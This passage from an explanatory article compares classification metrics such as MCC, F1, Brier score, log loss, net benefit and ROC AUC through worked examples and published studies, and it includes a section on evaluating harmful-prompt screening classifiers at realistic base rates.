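Under MCC, a caught positive is therefore worth five times as much when improving C as when improving A, although the positives are the same patients or emails. The rate approaches 9, as in balanced accuracy, for a model barely better than guessing, and 1, as in accuracy, for a model that makes almost no errors.

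MCC happens to rank these four models in the same order as total cost does at any ratio between about 3 and 5. That agreement can't hold in general. In Ferrer (2022), *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, three classifiers each make 250 errors on 500 positives and 500 negatives.

| Misses | False alarms | Total cost | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 250r | 0.58 |
| 125 | 125 | 125 + 125r | 0.50 |
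| 0 | 250 | 250 | 0.58 |

MCC ranks the classifier in the middle row last, even though its cost is the average of the other two and so can't be the highest at any cost ratio.

MCC's preference for lopsided decisions, which Ferrer calls arbitrary, has some logic because each lopsided classifier makes one kind of label that is always right. In the top row, for example, every flagged case is positive. Chicco and colleagues intended MCC to reward that reliability, but it has no extra value for a user who has already decided how bad each kind of error is.

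The F1 score has the same problem. Catching one more positive offsets 2 / F1 − 1 false alarms, which is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and falls to 1 at a perfect score. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) describes a cancer detection scenario in which F1 was highest for a more specific test, although missing a cancer could be fatal and a more sensitive test was available.

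### The best model at each cost ratio

When the error costs are known, there's no need to infer the best model from the metrics. After recalibrating all four models, a user can calculate the cost, FP + r × FN, at each possible threshold and choose the model and threshold with the lowest cost.

| Cost ratio | Best threshold, c | Cheapest choice | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | above 0.91 | flag nobody | 0 | 100 |
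| 0.1 to 0.93 | 0.52 to 0.91 | A | 2 | 80 |
| 0.93 to 2 | 0.33 to 0.52 | C, top group only | 30 | 50 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.17 to 0.33 | B | 50 | 40 |
| 5 to 70 | 0.014 to 0.17 | C, top two groups | 200 | 10 |
| above 70 | below 0.014 | flag everyone | 900 | 0 |

Each boundary is the ratio r at which two neighbouring choices cost the same. For example, B costs 50 + 40r and C with its top two groups flagged costs 200 + 10r, so the boundary between them is r = 5.

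D, which had the best log loss before recalibration, is never the best model here. At a ratio of 3, its best threshold gives a total cost of 228, compared with 170 for B. At a ratio of 10, the total is 480, compared with 300 for C. D's probabilities were already accurate before recalibration, but afterward the other models' probabilities are just as accurate, and at least one of those models always separates the cases more usefully.

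Some of these wins are small enough to be chance. At a ratio of 1, C's cost is 80, A's is 82 and D's is 84. B's largest advantage over C is at a ratio of 4.25, where B's cost is 220 and C's is 242.5. The table also uses the same cases to recalibrate the models and to judge them. C's win at ratios from 5 to 70 is the most secure result, because over most of that range its cost is far lower than any other model's.

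The picture is different for someone who uses the scores as delivered and sets the threshold to c, as the best-threshold rule suggests.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 82 | 90 | 210 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 242 | 170 | 230 | 228 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 802 | 450 | 900 | 480 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 4,002 | 2,050 | 900 | 900 |

At a ratio of 10, C goes from the lowest weighted error total to the highest. Its lowest score is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.091 flags everyone and produces 900 false alarms. B now has the lowest total, 450, and D's is slightly higher.

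At a ratio of 50, A and B do much worse than flagging everyone, because they give 0.01 to positives that a user with this ratio would want to flag. D avoids this because it is calibrated. At threshold c, a calibrated model does at least as well as at any other threshold, including those that flag everyone or nobody. D's log loss reflects this protection at every ratio, even though another model often does better at a particular user's ratio.

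### A classifier that wins on most metrics and loses money

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) begins with an invented factory that makes equal numbers of long-lasting and short-lived components. The two kinds go into different devices, and putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a long-lasting one causes expensive damage. Two classifiers, called X and Y here to distinguish them from the models above, sort the components.

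| Component and label | Gain per component | Share for X | Share for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, labelled correctly | 15 | 27% | 43% |
| Long-lasting, labelled short-lived | −35 | 23% | 7% |
| Short-lived, labelled correctly | 165 | 35% | 32% |
| Short-lived, labelled long-lasting | −335 | 15% | 18% |
| Average gain | | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Y has higher accuracy than X (0.75 against 0.62) and higher MCC (0.51 against 0.24), and it scores better on six of the seven metrics in the paper's comparison. But Y loses money, while X makes a profit. The classes are equal in size, so class imbalance can't be the cause.

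The cause is the cost ratio. Mislabelling a long-lasting component loses 15 − (−35) = 50, and mislabelling a short-lived one loses 165 − (−335) = 500, ten times as much. Y mislabels far fewer long-lasting components but slightly more short-lived ones. Y would be the better classifier if the ratio were below about 5.3, so choosing a classifier requires knowing how much worse one error is than the other.

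Dyrland and colleagues have the manager choose X, but the factory would earn even more by labelling every component short-lived. This baseline earns 0.5 × 165 − 0.5 × 35 = 65 per component, far more than either classifier, so on these figures the manager should use neither.

In decision theory, if each combination of true class and label has a certain utility, a classifier's total utility is the sum of the four confusion-matrix counts, each multiplied by its utility. A metric always ranks classifiers correctly only if it is such a sum, or rises and falls with one. Accuracy, the true positive rate and the true negative rate meet this condition for particular utilities. Precision, F1 and MCC don't, so they rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly whatever the utilities are.

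The logic is sound, but it depends on what the user values and on several premises.

**Additive costs.** The sum assumes that the cost of one error doesn't depend on how many others there are. That fails if a clinic can follow up only 110 patients, or if staff start ignoring alerts after too many false alarms. A fixed capacity actually makes the choice easier. Flores and colleagues show that if every model must flag exactly K cases, the cost is

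c × (K − TP) + (1 − c) × (P − TP) = c × K + (1 − c) × P − TP

Only the number of true positives now differs between models, so the model that catches the most positives is best at any cost ratio. But when false alarms make staff less attentive, no fixed set of utilities describes the harm.

The assumption of equal costs for all cases fails when, for example, losing a large customer is worse than losing a small one. Dyrland and colleagues would then give each case its own utilities and add up the results. Lombardo and colleagues tested a simpler approach, a weighted accuracy in which positives count r times as much as negatives. When every case has the same costs, this metric ranks models exactly as total cost does. When costs varied, it stayed closely aligned with total cost in almost all the scenarios they examined.

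Few people can state their utilities exactly, but a rough guess at the costs can be better than ignoring them. Dyrland and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers and counted how often different methods ranked them wrongly. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, guesses whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 led to 4% wrong rankings. Accuracy, the best of the standard metrics tested, got 8.7% wrong.

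The exact percentages depend on which utilities the simulation drew. In the uniform version that produced these figures, only about 13% of the draws had a cost ratio above 10 or below 1/10. The other version concentrated the draws around equal costs. Both versions make accuracy look better than it would on medical problems where cost ratios of 10 or 20 are common.

Dyrland and colleagues also show that accuracy is the right metric for someone with no idea which error is worse. The Brier score also gives all values of c equal weight, but the two metrics differ in when they assume the user learns c. If someone must fix the labels before learning c, the average cost equals the cost at c = 1/2, which accuracy measures. If each user can set a threshold after learning c, the average cost is half the Brier score.

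The paper's argument against balanced accuracy, which it rejects along with MCC, is wrong. Balanced accuracy is a weighted sum of true positives and true negatives, with weights that depend on the base rate. Dyrland and colleagues object to that dependence, but they also assume that all the classifiers are tested on the same data, which fixes the base rate and therefore the weights. On the worked example's test set, balanced accuracy ranks every possible pair of classifiers the same way total cost does at a cost ratio of 9.

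Ferrer reaches the same result by showing that balanced accuracy weights each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, also include balanced accuracy among their valid ranking scores when base rates are fixed. The objection does hold across test sets. At a base rate of 1%, the implied cost ratio would be 99 instead of 9, even though adding healthy people to a dataset doesn't make missing a disease more harmful.

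Piérard and colleagues also accept F1, which Dyrland and colleagues reject. Piérard and colleagues require only that a ranking satisfy certain consistency rules, whereas Dyrland and colleagues require it to match total utility. F1 always ranks a random mixture of two classifiers between them, which MCC does not always do. For Ferrer's three classifiers, F1 is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, with the evenly split one in the middle. But consistency doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked classifier has the lowest total error cost, which is what someone who bears that cost needs.

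### Net benefit

Medical researchers often report expected cost in another form, called net benefit. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how harmful they are:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × c / (1 − c)

The factor c / (1 − c) is 1 / r, so at a cost ratio of 10, ten false alarms cancel one true positive. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of 0. For a given c, net benefit equals the base rate minus expected cost / (1 − c), so both measures rank models the same way.

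The next table applies it to the worked example at a cost ratio of 10. The middle column divides each cost by 900, the cost of flagging everyone, which has the lower cost of the two constant decisions. Ferrer prefers this normalised cost to net benefit because a value above 1 means the model is worse than ignoring the data.

| Model, at a cost ratio of 10 | Cost | Normalised cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
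| A | 802 | 0.89 | 0.020 |
| B | 450 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| C, as delivered | 900 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| C, recalibrated | 300 | 0.33 | 0.070 |
| D | 480 | 0.53 | 0.052 |
| Flag everyone | 900 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

B's net benefit of 0.055 is equivalent to finding 55 positives per 1,000 cases with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, which shows whether the best model changes over the range of thresholds doctors consider reasonable.

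Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, use net benefit to criticise the Brier score. They imagine a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed but easy to treat. The Brier scores below for the two tests are calculated from the probability of disease each result implies. The last row shows the result of giving every patient a probability of 1.

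| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 50% | 95% | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Assume everyone has it | 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.000 |

The Brier score favors the highly specific test, which misses half the patients who have the disease. At a threshold of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, even treating everyone has a higher net benefit than using that test.

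Interpreting the Brier score in terms of error costs explains the result. The two tests have the same net benefit at c = 0.2, a cost ratio of 4. The sensitive test is better below that point and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score puts 80% of its weight on values of c above 0.2, although none of the users in this scenario have costs in that range.

Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt. They still accept it as an overall measure of predictions that is independent of any clinical scenario, and they have used it themselves early in model development.

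### Restricting the range of costs

Flores and colleagues interpret this criticism as a complaint about averaging over implausible cost ratios, so they average only over the plausible ones. For c between a and b, they raise every score below a to a and lower every score above b to b. They then compute the Brier score or log loss from these clipped scores and subtract the value of the same metric for the true labels, clipped the same way. The result is the part of the metric that comes from users with costs in that range.

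Dividing the Brier version by 2(b − a) gives the average cost. The paper's formula again lacks the 2, and its log loss formula needs a minus sign to give a positive cost.

For Assel and colleagues' two tests, restricting c to between 5% and 20% reverses the Brier ranking: the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18. Flores and colleagues also report close agreement with net benefit for several prediction models, but that part of their reproduction is doubtful. The model they label well calibrated has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, which shouldn't happen when the two rank patients identically and the sample has a million cases.

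In the worked example, suppose that a miss is between 1 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Model | Full log loss | Part from cost ratios of 1 to 10 | Same part after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| C | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.093 |
| D | 0.255 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Without recalibration, B replaces D as the best model, even though B's full log loss is much worse. B's scores of 0.99 and 0.01 are overconfident, but correcting them would not change the decisions of any user in this range. C still needs recalibration, after which it scores almost the same as B.

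Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer risk. Experts disagree about the level of risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Their suggested thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 59 down to 32. The researchers compared four models, one of which they had adjusted for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst full log loss, 0.193 against about 0.156 for the others, but the best log loss when only the suggested thresholds were counted, 0.0123 against 0.0153.

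These figures imply an average cost per woman of about 0.020 for the adjusted model and 0.025 for the other three. Offering the drug to everyone would cost about 0.023, so the adjusted model was only slightly better than using no model, and the other three were worse. The scores from those three were probably too low, in which case recalibration might have removed much of the difference.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a smoother alternative, closely related to Hand's H-measure, that gives more weight to clinically relevant costs without excluding the rest. Flores and colleagues object that users would have to specify how quickly the weights decrease away from the most plausible value, which is harder than naming a lowest and a highest threshold.

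If a strict range of thresholds ends at 20%, the metric can't distinguish a score of 0.3 from one of 0.9, so a model chosen with it may be unsuitable for a later decision with a higher threshold. The averages also assume that a missed positive does the same harm to everyone and that only the burden of unnecessary treatment varies. If patients differ in how much a miss would harm them, weighting them all equally can still favour the wrong model.

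## Choosing a metric and reporting the result

Users who weigh errors differently need different models, so the metric should fit the intended use. Ideally, evaluators should choose it before seeing results. Four questions narrow the choice.

1. Will people use the model's labels, its ranking of the cases or its probabilities?
2. Will they decide each case on its own, or can they act on only a fixed number of cases?
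3. How much worse is a missed positive than a false alarm, exactly or within a range?
4. Will the base rate in use match the test set's?

Whether a change improves a model can depend on how its scores will be used. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports what happened when a moderation model called Laya was given retrieved material to consult. Under one of its two interfaces, ROC AUC rose from 0.658 to 0.723, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5% and the Brier score worsened from 0.313 to 0.447. The change would help a team that ranks posts for human review, but a team that removes posts automatically should not adopt it without at least trying a new threshold.

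The fourth question has a simple correction if the positives and negatives in use are of the same kinds as in the test set. Write p for the test set's base rate, p′ for the one in use and r for the cost ratio. Total cost in use then ranks the models as total cost on the test set does at an adjusted ratio:

r′ = r × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but only 1% of cases are positive in use, compared with 10% in the worked example. The adjusted ratio is 10 × 0.0101 / 0.1111 = 0.91. This user should compare the models as if a miss were slightly less bad than a false alarm, because positives will be much rarer in use than in the example.

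Different answers lead to different choices among the four models:

| Use | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can follow up 110 of the 1,000 cases | positives among the 110 highest scores | B finds 60, C about 56 |
| Cases decided singly, cost ratio 10, scores recalibrated | total cost at the best threshold | C costs 300, B 450 |
| The same, but with 1% positives in use | total cost at a ratio of 0.91 | A, C and D almost level |
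| Labels fixed at a threshold of 0.5, errors equally bad | accuracy | A, D and B too close to separate |
| Probabilities passed on as they are to unknown users | log loss | D |

### Flores and colleagues' table, and a place for MCC

Flores and colleagues arrange the common metrics by the second and third questions. A known cost ratio fixes the threshold, so their rows divide the metrics by whether the threshold is known when someone chooses the model.

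| | Each case decided on its own | Fixed number of cases flagged, K |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold uncertain** | Brier score, log loss | ROC AUC, PR AUC |
| **Threshold known** | net benefit, accuracy | precision at K, recall at K |

Precision at K is the share of the K highest-scoring cases that are positive, and recall at K is the share of all positives found among those K cases. For a given K and test set, both depend only on the number of true positives, so they rank models identically. The table includes accuracy as a special case of net benefit with a cost ratio of 1, which Flores and colleagues consider unrealistic. They regard the top left cell as the most common situation in practice, although most of the papers they surveyed use metrics from the other three cells.

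ROC AUC belongs in the top right cell for a reason that is easy to check. Suppose that every quota, from no cases to all of them, is equally likely. Picking a quota at random is like setting the threshold at the score of a random case. The expected recall is then the probability that a random positive outranks that case, which is one half if the case is positive and the ROC AUC if it is negative:

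Average recall over all quotas = p / 2 + (1 − p) × ROC AUC

A higher ROC AUC therefore means a higher average recall. But few teams are as likely to follow up 900 cases as 90. If the quota is equally likely to be any number from 50 to 150 cases, C finds 51.9 positives on average, B 50.5, D 40.0 and A 26.4. C therefore finds only 1.4 more positives than B on average, despite its much higher ROC AUC.

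MCC isn't in the table. It uses labels at one threshold, so it would belong in the bottom row. In the right-hand cell it would be redundant, because models that flag equally many cases have the same order on MCC as on precision at K. In the left-hand cell, net benefit is the better choice whenever someone can name a cost ratio, because MCC has no fixed one. A reader who has only a published set of labels and no costs in mind can still use MCC to check that the labels are informative about both classes.

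### Why the published recommendations differ

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures for medical models that estimate a probability. They ask two things of each. It should be proper, as log loss and the Brier score are. It should also measure either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions with their costs properly included, not a mixture. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same counts and the same four recommendations:

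- ROC AUC, for how well the model separates the classes;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

Accuracy and MCC fail the first condition at most thresholds that doctors would use. For example, Model D's scores are correct, so a user with a cost ratio of 9 should flag every case that scores 0.1 or more. Lowering the middle score from 0.2 to 0.08 would make it wrong and put it below that threshold.

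| D's scores | Flagged at 0.1 | Accuracy | MCC | Total cost at a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.04 (correct) | 250 | 0.790 | 0.346 | 450 |
| 0.7, 0.08, 0.04 (wrong) | 40 | 0.916 | 0.408 | 660 |

The wrong scores do better on both metrics but cost the user almost 50% more. Van Calster and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. Their ovarian cancer model predicted too few malignant tumours among 894 women. Recalibration improved log loss and the Brier score but made most summary measures based on labels markedly worse at the recommended threshold of 10%.

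The same data show why Van Calster and colleagues want net benefit as well as ROC AUC. The model's ROC AUC is 0.91. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every patient advanced surgery, calculated from the published counts. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 patients an unnecessary advanced operation. That improvement is worthwhile, but it can't be worked out from the ROC AUC, and they say that no value of ROC AUC is high enough to make a model "useful".

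Their list is for describing one model, but someone with a results table has to choose between several. They say that proper overall measures, such as the Brier score, become more interesting for that task. They make no claim about problems where true negatives are not well defined, such as finding lesions in an image.

Chicco and Jurman want MCC to be the default metric. They repeated that advice in *Comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance”* (2025), a response to a tutorial by Orcales and colleagues that had recommended accuracy, precision, recall and F1. They tell readers to drop accuracy and F1, avoid ROC AUC whenever possible, and report MCC with recall, the true negative rate, precision, and the share of negative predictions that are correct. They add that MCC is "not a silver bullet", because it can be undefined. Orcales and colleagues do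 not appear to have published a reply.

One of the comment's examples is weaker than it looks because it uses only five cases, too few for any metric to be very informative. The cases are bacterial isolates from the tutorial, with three true positives, one false negative, one false positive and no true negatives. Accuracy is 0.60, F1 is 0.75 and MCC is −0.25, and Chicco and Jurman call MCC the only informative result. But the test set contains only one negative, and if the model had labelled it correctly, MCC would have been 0.61.

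Chicco and Jurman judge a finished set of labels, whereas Van Calster and colleagues judge probabilities that a doctor will use in a decision where one error is usually worse than the other. Van Calster and colleagues also object to using class imbalance as a measure of how much worse that error is, since imbalance is a property of the population and the harm of an error depends on the decision. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* prefers ROC AUC for a different reason, the stability of its rankings.

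For someone with a decision to make, Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument. On reporting, though, the camps are closer than their headlines suggest, because Van Calster and colleagues also accept the four rates as an optional addition. Those rates are worth more than MCC itself. Recall, precision and the false positive rate together give the base rate,

p / (1 − p) = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [false positive rate / recall]

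and from there a reader can work out the cost per case at any cost ratio. For Model B, this gives 1.2 × 0.0926 = 0.111, or 10% positives.

### A compromise ranking for benchmark organisers

The organiser of a public benchmark often has to publish one ranking without knowing how serious errors are for its users. If the organiser can't decide between two metrics, Piérard and colleagues suggest looking for a third whose ranking is exactly halfway between the other two. The distance between two rankings is the number of model pairs that appear in opposite order.

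Accuracy and balanced accuracy make a good example, because both are forms of weighted accuracy:

Weighted accuracy = (TN + r × TP) / (number of negatives + r × number of positives)

With r = 1 this is accuracy, and with r = 9 it is balanced accuracy on the worked example's test set. At a threshold of 0.5, the two metrics rank the four models in opposite orders. As r rises from 1 to 9, the six pairs of models swap order one at a time, at ratios of 1.19, 1.20, 1.25, 2.83, 3.03 and 5. Any r between 1.25 and 2.83 gives a ranking halfway between the two, with three of the six pairs swapped.

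| Metric | Ranking | Pairs reversed from accuracy | Pairs reversed from balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, D, B, C | 0 | 6 |
| Compromise, r from 1.25 to 2.83 | B, D, A, C | 3 | 3 |
| Plain average of the two | B, C, D, A | 5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | C, B, D, A | 6 | 0 |

The plain average is a poor compromise here because it ranks the models almost as balanced accuracy does. The models differ much more in balanced accuracy than in accuracy, so balanced accuracy has more influence on the average. Piérard and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 1% positives. They tried arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of seven pairs of metrics, and the resulting ranking often favored one metric of the pair almost as much as it could. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, didn't give a ranking halfway between theirs either.

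The halfway point depends on which models take part, which is a problem for an organiser who must announce the metric before the entries arrive. Piérard and colleagues suggest choosing the metric for an assumed spread of results. The choice then depends on that assumption. The compromise between the true positive and true negative rates was close to balanced accuracy when the simulated models ranged from poor to good, and close to accuracy when all of them were strong.

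The method also requires every model to be evaluated at the same base rate. It covers only a family of label-based metrics that includes accuracy, F1 and kappa, so it can't help when ROC AUC and log loss rank models differently. A compromise between two rankings is not the right ranking for any particular user. With the delivered labels and a cost ratio of 10, C is the best of the four models, but the compromise ranks it last. An organiser who needs a single winner may still want to use the method, but should publish the confusion matrices with the result.

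### A worked case: screening prompts for harmful content

Companies that run language models often screen prompts with a separate classifier that flags requests for harmful content. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tests detectors that instead use the language model's internal activations. The best simple detector, a linear classifier tested on 12 language models, had a ROC AUC of 0.975. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 70.6% of harmful ones.

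The share of alarms that are false depends on how much of the content is harmful, and test sets usually contain far more harmful content than real traffic does. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, compares its own test sets, 43.7% and 100% harmful, with results that an earlier paper reported on real user traffic. In that traffic, a classifier called Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of inputs, and 77.7% of those were harmful. It therefore caught harmful content in about 2.2% of all inputs, so the total share of harmful inputs was probably a few per cent. Other services may well have less harmful content.

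For 100,000 prompts, the activation-based detector would give these results if its two rates carried over:

| Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35,300 | 14,700 | 500 | 1% |
| 3% | 2,118 | 882 | 970 | 31% |
| 1% | 706 | 294 | 990 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 71 | 29 | 999 | 93% |

Whether 58% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it sends the prompt to a reviewer, the reviewer reads fewer than two and a half prompts for each harmful one found, which is a small workload. If it blocks the user or closes an account, it affects 990 innocent people. When 1% of prompts are harmful, using the detector is better than having no screening if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. When 0.1% are harmful, a miss has to be 14 times as bad.

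ROC AUC could reveal little of this, because the part of the curve with false positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A second detector in the same study had a ROC AUC of 0.962, only 0.013 lower, but it caught 60.7% of harmful prompts at the same limit, 99 fewer per 1,000 than the first. Among results with a ROC AUC above 0.96, the share caught varied by up to 34 percentage points between language models.

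Changing the metric also changes which models come closest to the leader. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and GLM came closest to its own guard on F1. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, its guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the runner-up was Qwen3.8-27B, with 66.1%. The researchers set these thresholds on the evaluation data itself, so the 5% limit might not hold exactly on new traffic. The limit is also lenient, because if 1% of requests were harmful, 86% of the leading guard's alarms would be false.

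Van Calster and colleagues object to limits like these in medicine, because a fixed minimum sensitivity or specificity corresponds to different relative weights on false positives and false negatives for different models. The objection is much weaker when positives are very rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, any detector held to a 1% false positive rate raises between 999 and 1,099 alarms per 100,000 prompts. The limit therefore nearly fixes the number of alarms, and when that number is fixed, the detector that catches the most positives is best whatever the weights are.

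A balanced test set can also rank guards in the wrong order. On the Polish traffic, precision was only 11.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B and about 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard. Guards that flag this freely can still have high recall and F1 when half the test items are harmful, and false alarms are impossible on an entirely harmful set. *Baszta* concludes that the order of the systems on one kind of data doesn't carry over to the other. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a guard with a broader policy can flag an input correctly under that policy and still be marked wrong.

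If letting a harmful prompt through is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% of prompts in use are harmful, then the adjusted cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is 50 × 0.0101 / 1 = 0.5 on a test set where half the prompts are harmful. A false alarm on that test set should therefore count twice as much as a miss.

This matters when choosing between specialised guards and general-purpose models. Hu found that four dedicated guards each had a lower false alarm rate than the general-purpose average of 32.9% of harmless items. Two of the guards also missed many harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 letting through 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. At a 1% base rate, a general-purpose model with that average false alarm rate would raise about 32,600 false alarms per 100,000 prompts. Few services could tolerate that, even if the model missed very little.

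### What to report

A reader who weighs errors differently can rank the models again only if the report contains enough to recompute the metrics. The most useful thing to publish is a file with the true label and every model's score for each test case. Readers can use it to compute all the metrics and run the paired tests, and researchers can sometimes publish it even when the underlying data are private. Van Calster and colleagues could not release their patients' records, but they published the predicted risk and the outcome for each of the 894 women.

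Without such a file, readers can still calculate everything except the paired tests from a table of the numbers of positives and negatives at each score, or in each narrow band of scores, like the table that introduced the four models. Some commercial guards don't return scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025) names Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, and so reports only recall, the false positive rate and F1. Recall and the false positive rate are still enough to calculate the false alarms at any base rate.

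A results table also needs some context:

- the number of positives and negatives, how the researchers collected them, and the base rate expected in use;
- the threshold, the reason for it, and the data on which the researchers chose it;
- the confusion matrix at that threshold, and at one or two others that users might prefer;
- a baseline that ignores the features of each case;
- a calibration plot, and whether the scores were recalibrated and on which cases;
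- an interval for the difference between the leading models, not only for each model;
- the range of cost ratios for which the recommended model is best.

For a screening classifier, recall at false positive rates of 1% and 5% is also worth reporting. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports recall at both limits alongside F1, and its guard caught 86.2% of harmful prompts at the 1% limit. Such a strict limit requires many harmless test items, because even with 1,000 of them, only the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Baygin and colleagues provide a more general checklist of 13 reporting items.

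### Common mistakes

Picking the metric after seeing the results is the most damaging mistake, because readers can't detect it. In the worked example, a researcher could truthfully present any of the four models as the winner on a respectable metric. Van Calster and colleagues call this "performance hacking" and recommend publishing a protocol in advance. The protocol should name the main metric, the threshold rule and the test for a difference between models. Researchers can still report other metrics if they say which one they chose in advance.

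Counting how many metrics each model wins is also a poor way to choose between them. Accuracy, F1, kappa and MCC all come from the same four confusion-matrix counts, so a tally of these metrics and log loss gives the predicted labels four times as much weight as the probabilities. In the factory example, the classifier that won on six of seven metrics was the one that lost money.

Setting the threshold where the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is highest maximises balanced accuracy. Many researchers treat this as a neutral choice, but it implicitly counts a false negative as 9 times as bad as a false positive in the worked example, and 999 times as bad for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Van Calster and colleagues say the threshold should be based on the medical consequences instead.

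Comparing a new model's result with a number from someone else's paper is also a mistake. The other test set may have had a different base rate, as with the Polish guards, or easier cases, and even ROC AUC doesn't correct for easier cases. Running both models on the same cases avoids these problems.
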